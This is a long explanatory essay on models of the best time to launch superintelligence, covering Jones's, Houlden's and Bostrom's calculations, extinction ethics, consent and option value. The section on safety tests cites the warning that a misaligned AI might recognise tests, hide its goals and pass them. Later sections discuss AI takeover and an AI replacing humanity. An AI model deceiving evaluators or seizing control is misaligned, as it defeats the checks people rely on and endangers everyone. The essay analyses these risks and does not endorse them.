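Tom Houlden (2024) extended the simple model in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*. Jones had assumed that growth stops when AI does. Houlden let the economy grow at 2% a year without AI and spread the risk over time. With 10% growth from AI, a yearly risk of 1% and γ just above 1, the optimal time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15, which reduced the total chance of extinction from about 31% to 14%. In one case with higher risk aversion, the planner no longer switched AI on at all.

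These results make sense because AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten. Extinction is also a greater loss, since it would destroy a future in which people would have grown richer even without AI. If AI brings 30% growth, the 2% growth without AI matters much less and the results barely change.

Houlden then let the planner pause for six months while researchers made AI safer. He assumed 30% growth under AI and that the pause would cut a 1% yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised total welfare only when risk aversion was low and either the planner discounted the future lightly or the pause achieved the larger reduction. The largest gain in the value of the future was 3.27%, and the losses were around 0.4%.

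In this model, greater risk aversion makes a pause less attractive. A more risk-averse planner runs AI only briefly, so a slightly lower yearly risk saves fewer lives, while the pause still delays the gains.

When Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10% for each year of waiting, the best pause was five years in one case, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which cut it to 0.27%. In his original table, the best choice in many other cases was not to pause, but in August 2025 he reported an error in the code and said that, once it was corrected, pausing was better in some of those cases. These results assume that safety improves steadily while AI is off, and Houlden warns that this would be unlikely without investment in safety. He also leaves out what people might learn about the danger while they wait, which the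 economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have studied.

Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced, and says that his calculations apply once it can't. A risk below the cutoff is therefore a reason to prefer AI to never having it, but not a reason to launch now. His formulas also imply that, at γ = 2, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.2 percentage points for an AI that only raises growth, or by about 0.6 points for one that would also halve mortality. So someone who would accept a 20% risk rather than never have AI should still wait a year if that would bring the risk down to 19%.

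## When does Bostrom's timing model say to launch?

Jones mostly compared a world with AI to a world without it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom mainly asked when to launch superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any person. The planner in his model can launch it now, later or never, and wants to give the people alive today as many years of life as possible.

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and these chances add up. The operation could kill the patient or add many healthy years. The patient can also wait for a better surgeon, but may die first. Surgery risks only the patient's life, though, while a launch puts everyone at risk. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the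 danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his analysis, so future generations don't count, and he leaves out exotic possibilities such as our living in a simulation. On the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could be part of a better one. He also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

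### Now or never

The simplest version of the model has no option to wait. People have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

If the launch kills everyone with probability *p*, remaining life expectancy is (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years people would have left without AI as long as *p* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If AI would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

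When a commenter objected to treating a 97% risk as acceptable, Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. It doesn't account for how the gains are distributed or whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth.

Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatments. Access greatly affects the cutoff. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the cutoff 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the cutoff would be 25%, and the other 99 would be taking that risk without gaining any years.

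### When is another year's wait worthwhile?

Safety research might make a later launch less dangerous, so the planner has to weigh the lower risk against the people who die in the meantime. The calculation uses four numbers:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match 40 years of remaining life.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
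- *p* is the risk that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk.

Waiting another year lowers the risk by about *k* × *p*. It also costs the lives of a share *m*₀ of the population, of whom a share 1 − *p* would have survived a launch. Against this, everyone else gets a year of life before the gamble, worth 1/1,400 of the life they hope to gain. So the planner should wait as long as

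*k* × *p* > *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

Rearranging this gives the risk at which to launch:

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

Suppose a launch today carries a 50% risk and *k* is 0.1, so that the risk falls by about 9.5% a year. Waiting another year removes about 5 percentage points of risk and does harm equivalent to 1.2 points, so the planner waits. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it. At a risk of 19.4%, the benefit and harm of waiting another year are both about 1.9 points, so the planner launches.

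The risk takes nine and a half years to fall that far. By then, 21% of the people alive at the start have died of other causes. But 64% can expect to reach the long life that follows a successful launch, compared with 50% if the planner had launched immediately. Life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 900.

Bostrom's appendix gives the launch date rather than the launch risk:

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

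where *p*₀ is the starting risk. This is the same rule, because *t* is the time a risk of *p*₀ takes to fall to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

### Why do fast and slow progress both favour an early launch?

The next table gives waits from the forum version of Bostrom's paper, along with the launch risk that his formula implies.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
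|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

(The forum version misprints the 31.4 years as 14.3, as a commenter who recalculated the table noticed.)

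If safety hardly improves, people die during the wait and the survivors face almost the same risk. With no progress at all, the planner launches at any risk up to 97%, the same cutoff as in a now-or-never choice. If safety improves very quickly, the planner waits for a much lower risk but reaches it soon. Waits are long at intermediate rates, when progress justifies waiting but takes years to lower the risk enough.

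The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%. If launching today carried a 5% risk of extinction, the planner in Bostrom's model should launch immediately unless safety work could cut that risk by more than about 37% a year.

### Does the model count too many deaths?

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the real rate of 0.76%. The figures differ because his model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old, so a short wait would result in far fewer deaths than the model predicts.

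Under the same rule, with the real death rate and *k* = 0.1, the risk at which to launch falls from 19.4% to 6.4%. If the risk starts at 50%, the wait grows from nine and a half years to almost 21. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the best wait is between those two figures. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to as much as 11 years.

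This correction matters less to an optimist who thinks the risk is already low. If the starting risk is 5%, launching immediately is still best unless safety work could cut the risk by more than about 12% a year.

### Binder's earlier model

Bostrom cites a simpler forerunner, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Binder also weighed the risk of launching superintelligence against a danger that accumulates while the world waits, but he counted only catastrophes that would end humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and not individual deaths from age or illness.

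If this background danger has a yearly probability *m*, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to *m* / (*m* + *k*). For *m* = 0.1% and *k* = 0.1, that is about 1%, and the risk takes 39 years to fall that far from 50%. Bostrom's formula matches Binder's if nobody dies after a successful launch. Almost all of the difference between launching at 1% risk and at 19% therefore comes from what each author thinks is lost by waiting.

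The formula also shows why a threatened government might launch too early for everyone else's good. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a 9% risk to launch.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. The table shows their effect when the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
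|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People dislike gambling with their lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes waiting more attractive because it shrinks the value of centuries far in the future, while the years that people would lose by dying soon keep most of their weight. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait is 784 years, so people alive today would never see the launch.

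The prospect of a better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because extinction would prevent that life. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, a planner facing a 50% risk of extinction that fell by 10% a year should wait 3.6 years.

If life after launch is much better, a higher discount rate can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, since impatient people want the better life sooner. When life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But if the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year, the same change lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31, even when life after launch is twice as good.

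Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He uses a risk aversion of 0.26 from health economics, which applies to length of life, whereas Jones's γ applies to income. At 0.26, a person would refuse the coin flip if winning doubled their remaining life, but accept it if winning multiplied their remaining life by 2.6.

Many people are surely more cautious than that. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for the chance to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, while Bostrom's figure rests on studies of how people value a longer life. But nobody knows whether that figure still holds for a life of 1,400 years.

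### Why move fast and then pause?

So far, the planner could launch at any time and safety improved at a constant rate. In a fuller version, Bostrom separates the years before AGI exists, which he calls phase 1, from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely, which he calls phase 2. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of phase 2, when researchers can also use the AGI as an assistant, and to slow down as they run out of easy problems. He divides the pause into four parts:

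| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% (10% in some scenarios) | 40% (31%) |
| 2d | No end | 2% | Falls slowly |

If developers had AGI today and risk fell by 5% a year in 2c, the planner should launch immediately at a starting risk of 1%, after 3.6 months at 5%, and after 1.3 years at 20% or 50%. At 80% or more, it should wait 6.3 years.

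Bostrom also lets the planner speed up phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50%, falls by 5% a year until then. The best plan is to build AGI as soon as possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Keeping to the original schedule and then pausing for the same time would lower the risk to 20% but delay the launch by five years.

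The case for speed in this example depends heavily on the inflated death rate. At 2.5% a year, a person alive today has a 72% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch under the fast plan, and 68% under the slow one. At 0.76%, the slow plan is safer, with a 76% chance of survival against 73% for the fast plan. Bostrom's planner might still prefer the fast plan, because the planner also discounts the future and expects life to be twice as good after launch.

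Bostrom also assumes that hurrying doesn't reduce the gains from studying AGI once it exists. Researchers who reach AGI five years early would have had less time to develop tests and other methods. If they therefore learned less from the system, the planner would have less reason to hurry.

The case for pausing late is stronger than the case for speeding up, but the exact pause lengths mean little. Of the 44 pauses in the main table for this version, 32 end exactly when one of Bostrom's phases ends. A 1.3-year pause is often best in the model because Bostrom assumed that progress slows sharply after that point.

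A planner who hurries to AGI must also be able to pause on reaching it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) replaces the single planner with two competing states. Each can make its AGI safer by testing it longer, but may lose the race by doing so. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody controls the timing the way his model assumes, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If speeding up also sped up rivals, the leader could reach AGI sooner but have no time left to pause.

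### What if death rates change before the launch?

AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons. Bostrom calculates that if the death rate doubled when AGI arrived, the best pause for a risk that starts at 20% would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

Medical advances would favor a longer pause. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year without superintelligence, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a lower discount rate of 1.5%, it would be almost 15 years.

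One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such advances are, although they could change his conclusion. Others suggested cryonics, which means freezing dead people in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it works, fewer deaths during a pause would be final.

Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing or cryonics would justify a later launch. But he replied that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, even though he thinks current methods have a fair chance of preserving people well enough. He gave no probabilities, so the objection stands. The objection also strengthens Wood's case for funding experiments on ageing in mice.

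### Can safety tests set the date?

A real planner would not know the risk. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that the starting risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, each equally likely. Developers run a test every time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the planner updates the risk estimate and decides whether to launch or keep working.

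If AGI already exists, this planner waits an average of 1.4 years when the starting risk is actually 1%, because it takes time to find out that the system is safe, and 8.9 years when it is 99%. Compared with launching on the best fixed date, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If risk falls faster in phase 2c, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk.

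These gains are small, partly because the imagined tests are weak. A system with a starting risk of 20% would pass the first three tests about two-thirds of the time. Better tests could produce much larger gains.

But the model also assumes that dangerous systems usually fail safety tests. Haggstrom points to growing evidence that current AI systems are becoming aware of their situation, and warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its goals or abilities. If the most dangerous systems could recognise a test and behave well, they would pass, and the planner would launch them early. Bostrom also calls it crucial that decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, which a company racing its rivals might not be.

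### Who gains most from an early launch?

The best launch date differs from person to person. Someone who expects to live another five years has a death rate of about 20% a year. At *k* = 0.1, that person gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 66%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch. If only years of life count, this person should wait as long as they stay healthy and the risk keeps falling.

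Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them would not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch. Populations in poor countries are younger, but he finds that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

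Bostrom also considers the opposite view, that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life. This would give more weight to the young and justify a much longer wait. He rejects it because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly when people are ill or lonely, which AI might change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

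The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whose interests should come first. A failed launch would take about 60 years of life from a 20-year-old and perhaps five from an 85-year-old. Someone who gives priority to people with short lives therefore has reason both to protect the young from a risky launch and to launch sooner for the sake of the old.

### How much do the remaining assumptions matter?

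Bostrom assumes that death rates fall on launch day, whereas new treatments usually take years to reach patients. As in the break-even calculations, adding a delay hardly changes the result. If cures always arrived 12 years after launch, the launch risk in the worked case would be 19.2% instead of 19.4%.

A commenter suspected that Bostrom had chosen 1,400 years so that his tables would show a variety of waits, because a million years would make an immediate launch best in almost every case. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily", but replied that even a billion years would not have that effect in his fuller models. It wouldn't in the simplest timing model either, where an infinite lifespan would raise the launch risk only to 20%. But a much smaller benefit would change the result. If AI added just 20 years of life, the launch risk would fall to 6.7%, and the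 wait from a starting risk of 50% would be 20 years.

The assumed rate of safety progress, *k*, is harder to defend, because nobody knows the true rate. Suppose the risk is 50% and the planner launches immediately, believing that *k* is 0.01. If *k* is really 0.1, people lose about 200 years of life expectancy compared with the best wait. If the planner instead believes that *k* is 0.1 and waits nine and a half years, but *k* is really 0.01, people lose about 90 years. In this case, waiting too long loses fewer years than launching too early, even at Bostrom's high death rate.

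Another commenter argued that the planner would never launch, because anyone who ran the model again a year later would get the same advice to wait. This is wrong as long as safety improves. A year into the nine-and-a-half-year wait, the risk has fallen to 45% and the remaining wait is eight and a half years. Bostrom does see a related danger in practice, because if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to put the launch off.

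The commenter who recalculated the waiting times also tested how much they depend on ignoring future generations. Even a modest concern for those generations can delay the best launch date by a decade. Suppose people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer for them. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%.

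The researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that people would ignore the paper's caveats and quote it in support of faster AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Haggstrom fears that policymakers will do the same. Anyone who quotes it that way would have to leave out that it recommends waiting several years when the risk is high and safety is improving.

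## May the living accept this risk for everyone?

Jones's and Bostrom's planners add up what each person stands to gain or lose. Someone can accept all their numbers and still reject the result. They may think that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, that people not yet born also count, or that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them.

### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

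In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of one person in ten, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones (2025) put the idea on a slide: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I."

Suppose that 1% of people die each year without AI. AI-driven medicine halves that to 0.5%, but each year there is also a 0.4% chance that AI kills everyone. Each person's yearly risk of death falls from 1% to 0.9%, and their chance of surviving a century rises from 37% to 41%. Everyone is better off by that measure, but humanity's chance of dying out within the century rises from zero to 33%.

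Jones concedes that his cutoffs might be lower if the planner treated extinction as worse. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic reason for doing so in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the wars was far greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild a civilisation that might last a very long time.

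### Would Bostrom's planner kill 97% of people?

Bostrom's model also treats a chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of the same fraction of people. In a footnote, he writes that the probability of doom could more generally be "the expected fraction of the human population that dies" at launch. In his now-or-never model, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. A commenter on LessWrong objected that if probabilities and fractions are interchangeable, the planner should also accept a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives everyone else 1,400 years.

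With 8 billion people alive, 7.76 billion would die. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, slightly more than the 320 billion that everyone would have had without AI. The commenter then argued as follows:

1. Killing 97% of people to lengthen the lives of the rest would be horrific.
2. A 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse for anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, because the mass killing leaves survivors who can have children.
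3. A launch at 97% risk is therefore horrific too.

The commenter applied the same reasoning to lower risks. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 5% a year, Bostrom's simplest timing model recommends launching once the risk falls to 32%, which by that reasoning is equivalent to killing 2.6 billion people.

Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology continue, even if the results are the same. This is a good point. Cars kill more than a million people a year and hardly anyone wants to ban them, but nobody would let a government shoot a million people to speed up transport. Much of the horror in the commenter's example comes from the deliberate killing. But this defence weakens as the risk rises. A company that expected its AI to kill a third of humanity could hardly excuse itself by saying it meant no harm.

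He also pointed out that the killing would leave people with very unequal lives, which some egalitarians mind even when everyone had the same chance. Extinction would avoid that inequality. But to reject the commenter's claim that extinction is worse, an egalitarian would have to prefer no survivors to 240 million, and few would.

A defender could also abandon the 97% cutoff, which comes from the crudest version of the model. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the cutoff falls to 44%, but killing 44% of humanity is not much more acceptable.

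The objection is a good reason not to read these cutoffs as morally acceptable levels of risk, but it doesn't show that every risk is unacceptable. A 0.01% chance of extinction corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths, fewer than cars cause in a year, so even someone who counts extinction as several times worse than the deaths alone might accept that risk for a large enough benefit.

Counting only deaths also leaves out the other part of catastrophic AI risk, permanent loss of control. Bostrom writes that, on his assumptions, the tolerable probability of a misaligned superintelligence could plausibly be as high as 100%, since such an AI might not kill everyone. This conclusion holds only if the AI also gives the survivors their 1,400 years of life and they lose nothing that matters by living under its rule.

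### Do possible future people count?

Bostrom himself wrote the best-known argument that extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he assumed that an average star could support 10 billion people, so the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, could hold 10^23 people. Every second of delay in settling it would lose the potential for about 100 trillion lives.

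Bostrom concluded that this argument favors reducing the risk of extinction over hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years loses at most about 1% of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. On the impersonal view, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Bostrom noted in the same essay that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today benefit only if the technology arrives in time for them. His 2026 paper covers only that view. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but left it for future work "which might never get done". Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who criticised the paper's indifference to most people's preferences, thinks Bostrom is responsible for that choice and can't publish the case for haste first,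 then disown it as merely what one perspective implies.

The table shows how much a one-year delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile, if AI would otherwise end all deaths. The middle rows assume 130 million births a year, roughly today's number, and count every life equally.

| What extinction destroys | Break-even for a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| The 8 billion people alive now | 0.76 points |
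| Those people and the next century's births | 0.29 points |
| Those people and the next 1,000 years' births | 0.044 points |
| The future in "Astronomical Waste" | 0.0000001 points |

A person can reach a figure far below 0.76 without believing in galactic colonies. A year's delay that would lower the risk by 0.1 points fails the test if only the living count, but passes easily for someone who also counts future generations and expects humanity to last another thousand years.

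Häggström has come to see future generations as an impractical detour in this debate. He puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, and asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now when AI might kill everyone alive by 2030. If the risk is that high, the danger to people alive today may well be enough to justify caution. But if an optimist thinks the risk is around 1%, the case for caution can depend on how much weight they give to future people.

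### Would AI replace what extinction destroys?

Barnett thinks the argument in "Astronomical Waste" applies much better to an asteroid than to AI. A large enough asteroid could permanently end intelligent life on Earth. An AI that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build its own civilisation and perhaps settle the galaxies itself. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but not for the 10^23 who might follow, because AIs would take their place. If he is right, the break-even is again the figure in the first row of the table.

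The argument covers only catastrophes that the AI survives. In Toby Tremlett's example of an AI-designed biological weapon, the disaster could happen before AI could maintain itself. With nobody to run the power plants, the AI would fail too, and nothing would replace humanity.

Even a surviving AI might have no experiences at all, leaving what Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks it is deeply confused to suppose that only biological brains can produce moral value. He may be right, but the replacement argument also depends on the AI's experiences being good. In a comment on Barnett's essay, Dylan Richardson doubted that AI minds would be enough like ours for anyone to assume this. An AI might have only brief bursts of experience while it pursued a goal, or it might mostly suffer.

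Denkenberger, also in the comments, objected that the argument works only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in value. If the AI's future is worse by only one part in a billion, and 10^23 lives are at stake, the difference is worth 100 trillion lives, or 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

This arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally if the AI's future is the better one. If nobody has any idea which future would be better, the AI's could just as easily be worth 100 trillion lives more, and the two possibilities cancel out. Critics of Barnett therefore need a reason to expect a human future to be better. One reason is that children usually inherit much of what their parents care about, whereas an AI that had just killed everyone would have shown how little it cared about other minds. This isn't proof, but it makes the human future seem more likely to be better.

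Barnett answered Denkenberger that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the day when AI controls the world, so people would gain only an extra period of human control that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that humanity will probably lose control eventually, but replied that the stakes remain astronomical unless this is certain, because a 1% chance of keeping control for good would still be worth 10^21 lives. Readers who find such numbers hard to take seriously can use the middle rows of the table, where even an extra century cuts the break-even by more than half.

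### Can anyone predict effects that last a billion years?

Barnett also argues that forecasts about the distant future are worthless. Housing experts disagree about what a policy will do in 20 years, and no sensible government would enter a catastrophic war because someone had calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years. Barnett concludes that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future must show that delay has a permanent and predictable effect.

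Extinction is one of the few events with such an effect. Nobody can predict what people will be doing in a million years, but if humanity dies out this century, there will be no people then. Charlie Guthmann made a similar point with chimpanzees. An observer 5 million years ago who learned that humans were coming couldn't have predicted the details, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that chimpanzees would become rarer.

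This answers only part of Barnett's challenge, because he asks about the effects of delay. A pause that only moves extinction from 2040 to 2045 has no permanent effect, but one that gives researchers time to make AI safe might. Whether it would depends on what happens in the next few decades. Barnett doubts that a pause would make AI safer, because he thinks technologies become safer mainly through widespread use.

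Guthmann added that Barnett can't call the harms unknowable and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. The objection is only half fair, because Barnett limits himself to effects on people alive today. But predicting a cure for ageing by a given decade is also bold.

### Who may agree to the risk?

The heart patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison would have to consent to the operation. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks who has consented to advanced AI. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver.

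Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asked. When Häggström was writing, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the 8 billion people Häggström thought he might be endangering. Häggström accepts that AI offers far more than five minutes, but argues that Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver because so much more is at stake.

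Yet he concluded in the same paper that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't suit projects that affect a whole society. If everyone had a veto, a single refusal could stop any such project, and the technological progress that has made the world rich would end. Without one, some people must bear a risk they refused. He asked instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

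In his 2026 essay, Häggström goes further and calls for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He takes Bostrom's silence on the subject as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". American voters could perhaps meet the 2025 standard for an American company, although Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk. A world majority would be a fairer test, but there is no world election to establish one. Neither standard protects the people who vote no, or the roughly 2 billion children who can't vote.

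Supporters of an early launch can make the same complaint about delay, because nobody has asked the people it might harm for their consent either. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from launching soon. Some of them might die because of a moratorium.

One answer is that needing treatment doesn't entitle anyone to endanger other people. A dying patient may take an experimental drug but may not force it on the neighbours. But we do let people endanger each other without asking, for instance by driving past pedestrians, because the risk is small and the benefit is shared. The size of the risk therefore matters for AI too. If launching it had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the patient's complaint about being denied treatment would seem stronger than the neighbours' complaint about being endangered, but at 10% it would seem much weaker.

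A vote between launching and waiting would at least let both old and young people take part. Their votes might not split neatly by age because, as Bostrom notes, old people may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people an earlier one for their parents' sake. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. But counting every vote equally would not account for how much more an 85-year-old stands to lose from a long wait than a healthy 20-year-old.

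Voters would also need to know which risk they were accepting. Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. If everyone voted according to their own limit, the median voter's limit would decide the outcome.

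Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, the total risk would pass 50% after only 35 releases. People could therefore consent to each release and end up exposed to a total risk that almost none of them would have accepted.

### How much risk would the public accept?

Recent polls give more information about what people fear than about what they would accept. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a national poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not rank AI that high.

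"Don't care" is a harsh reading of these answers. A voter may think extinction likely and still put rent or wages first, because politicians can do something about them this year. Ranking AI below other problems also doesn't mean agreeing to the risk. Häggström cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as signs that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race towards superintelligence, so many people may object without making AI their main concern.

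Respondents to the Australian survey that Noetel reported came closer to setting a limit on acceptable risk, because they wanted AI to meet aviation safety standards. A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight is far below one in a million, so anyone who meant this literally would reject Aaronson's 2%. But people who endorse a standard haven't necessarily considered what they would give up to meet it, and few of them would have had a cure for ageing in mind.

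A direct question about acceptable risk would have its own problems. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, an earlier study of American opinion, warns that people who answer in probabilities may not understand what the different numbers imply. It adds that their answers are likely to depend heavily on the wording and the options offered. Someone who picks 1% from a list that runs from 0% to 100% might pick a much smaller number if the list included options as small as one in a million.

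Consent also has to be informed. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked people to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts them as aware of the danger from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting, which is a weak test of informed consent. A referendum campaign could make more people aware, but it would also expose voters to advertising from companies that want permission to go ahead.

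## Which of the two errors can be corrected?

Critics of the optimists argue that the two errors differ in whether they can be corrected, not just in size. A later government can lift a ban on an AI that would have been safe, but if a company launches an AI that kills everyone, nobody remains to learn from the mistake. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002), long before he built his timing model, that humanity can't manage such dangers by trial and error.

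A needless ban can be repealed and extinction can't be undone, but repeal doesn't bring back the patients who died during the ban. If AI would have ended ageing and the ban lasts a century, nearly everyone alive today dies without the cure. They still get their ordinary lifespans, which extinction would have cut short, but on the person-affecting view they permanently lose the extra years AI would have given them. The two errors are much further apart on the impersonal view, because people born after the ban can still build AI, while extinction would prevent any further births.

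### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper about whether to develop wild land.

Suppose a dam would be worth $100 million but would flood a valley worth either $20 million or $160 million, with equal odds. A survey next year will show which. The valley is worth $90 million on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam now and gets $100 million. A planner who waits for the survey builds only if the valley is worth $20 million and otherwise keeps the valley, which yields $130 million on average. The option to wait is therefore worth $30 million, and the planner should wait if a year's delay costs less than that.

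Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

The $30 million comes entirely from the survey. Without the survey, the planner would know no more next year than now and would build the same dam a year late.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may prove harmful, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time.

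The best plan in this model is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. Without regulation, companies adopt it too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but generally isn't enough, since the same fault could do far more harm in a power grid than in a film studio.

If the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Adopting a year earlier brings only one extra year of benefits, while irreversible damage keeps growing with the technology. Optimists therefore can't assume that more powerful AI always strengthens the case for adopting it quickly.

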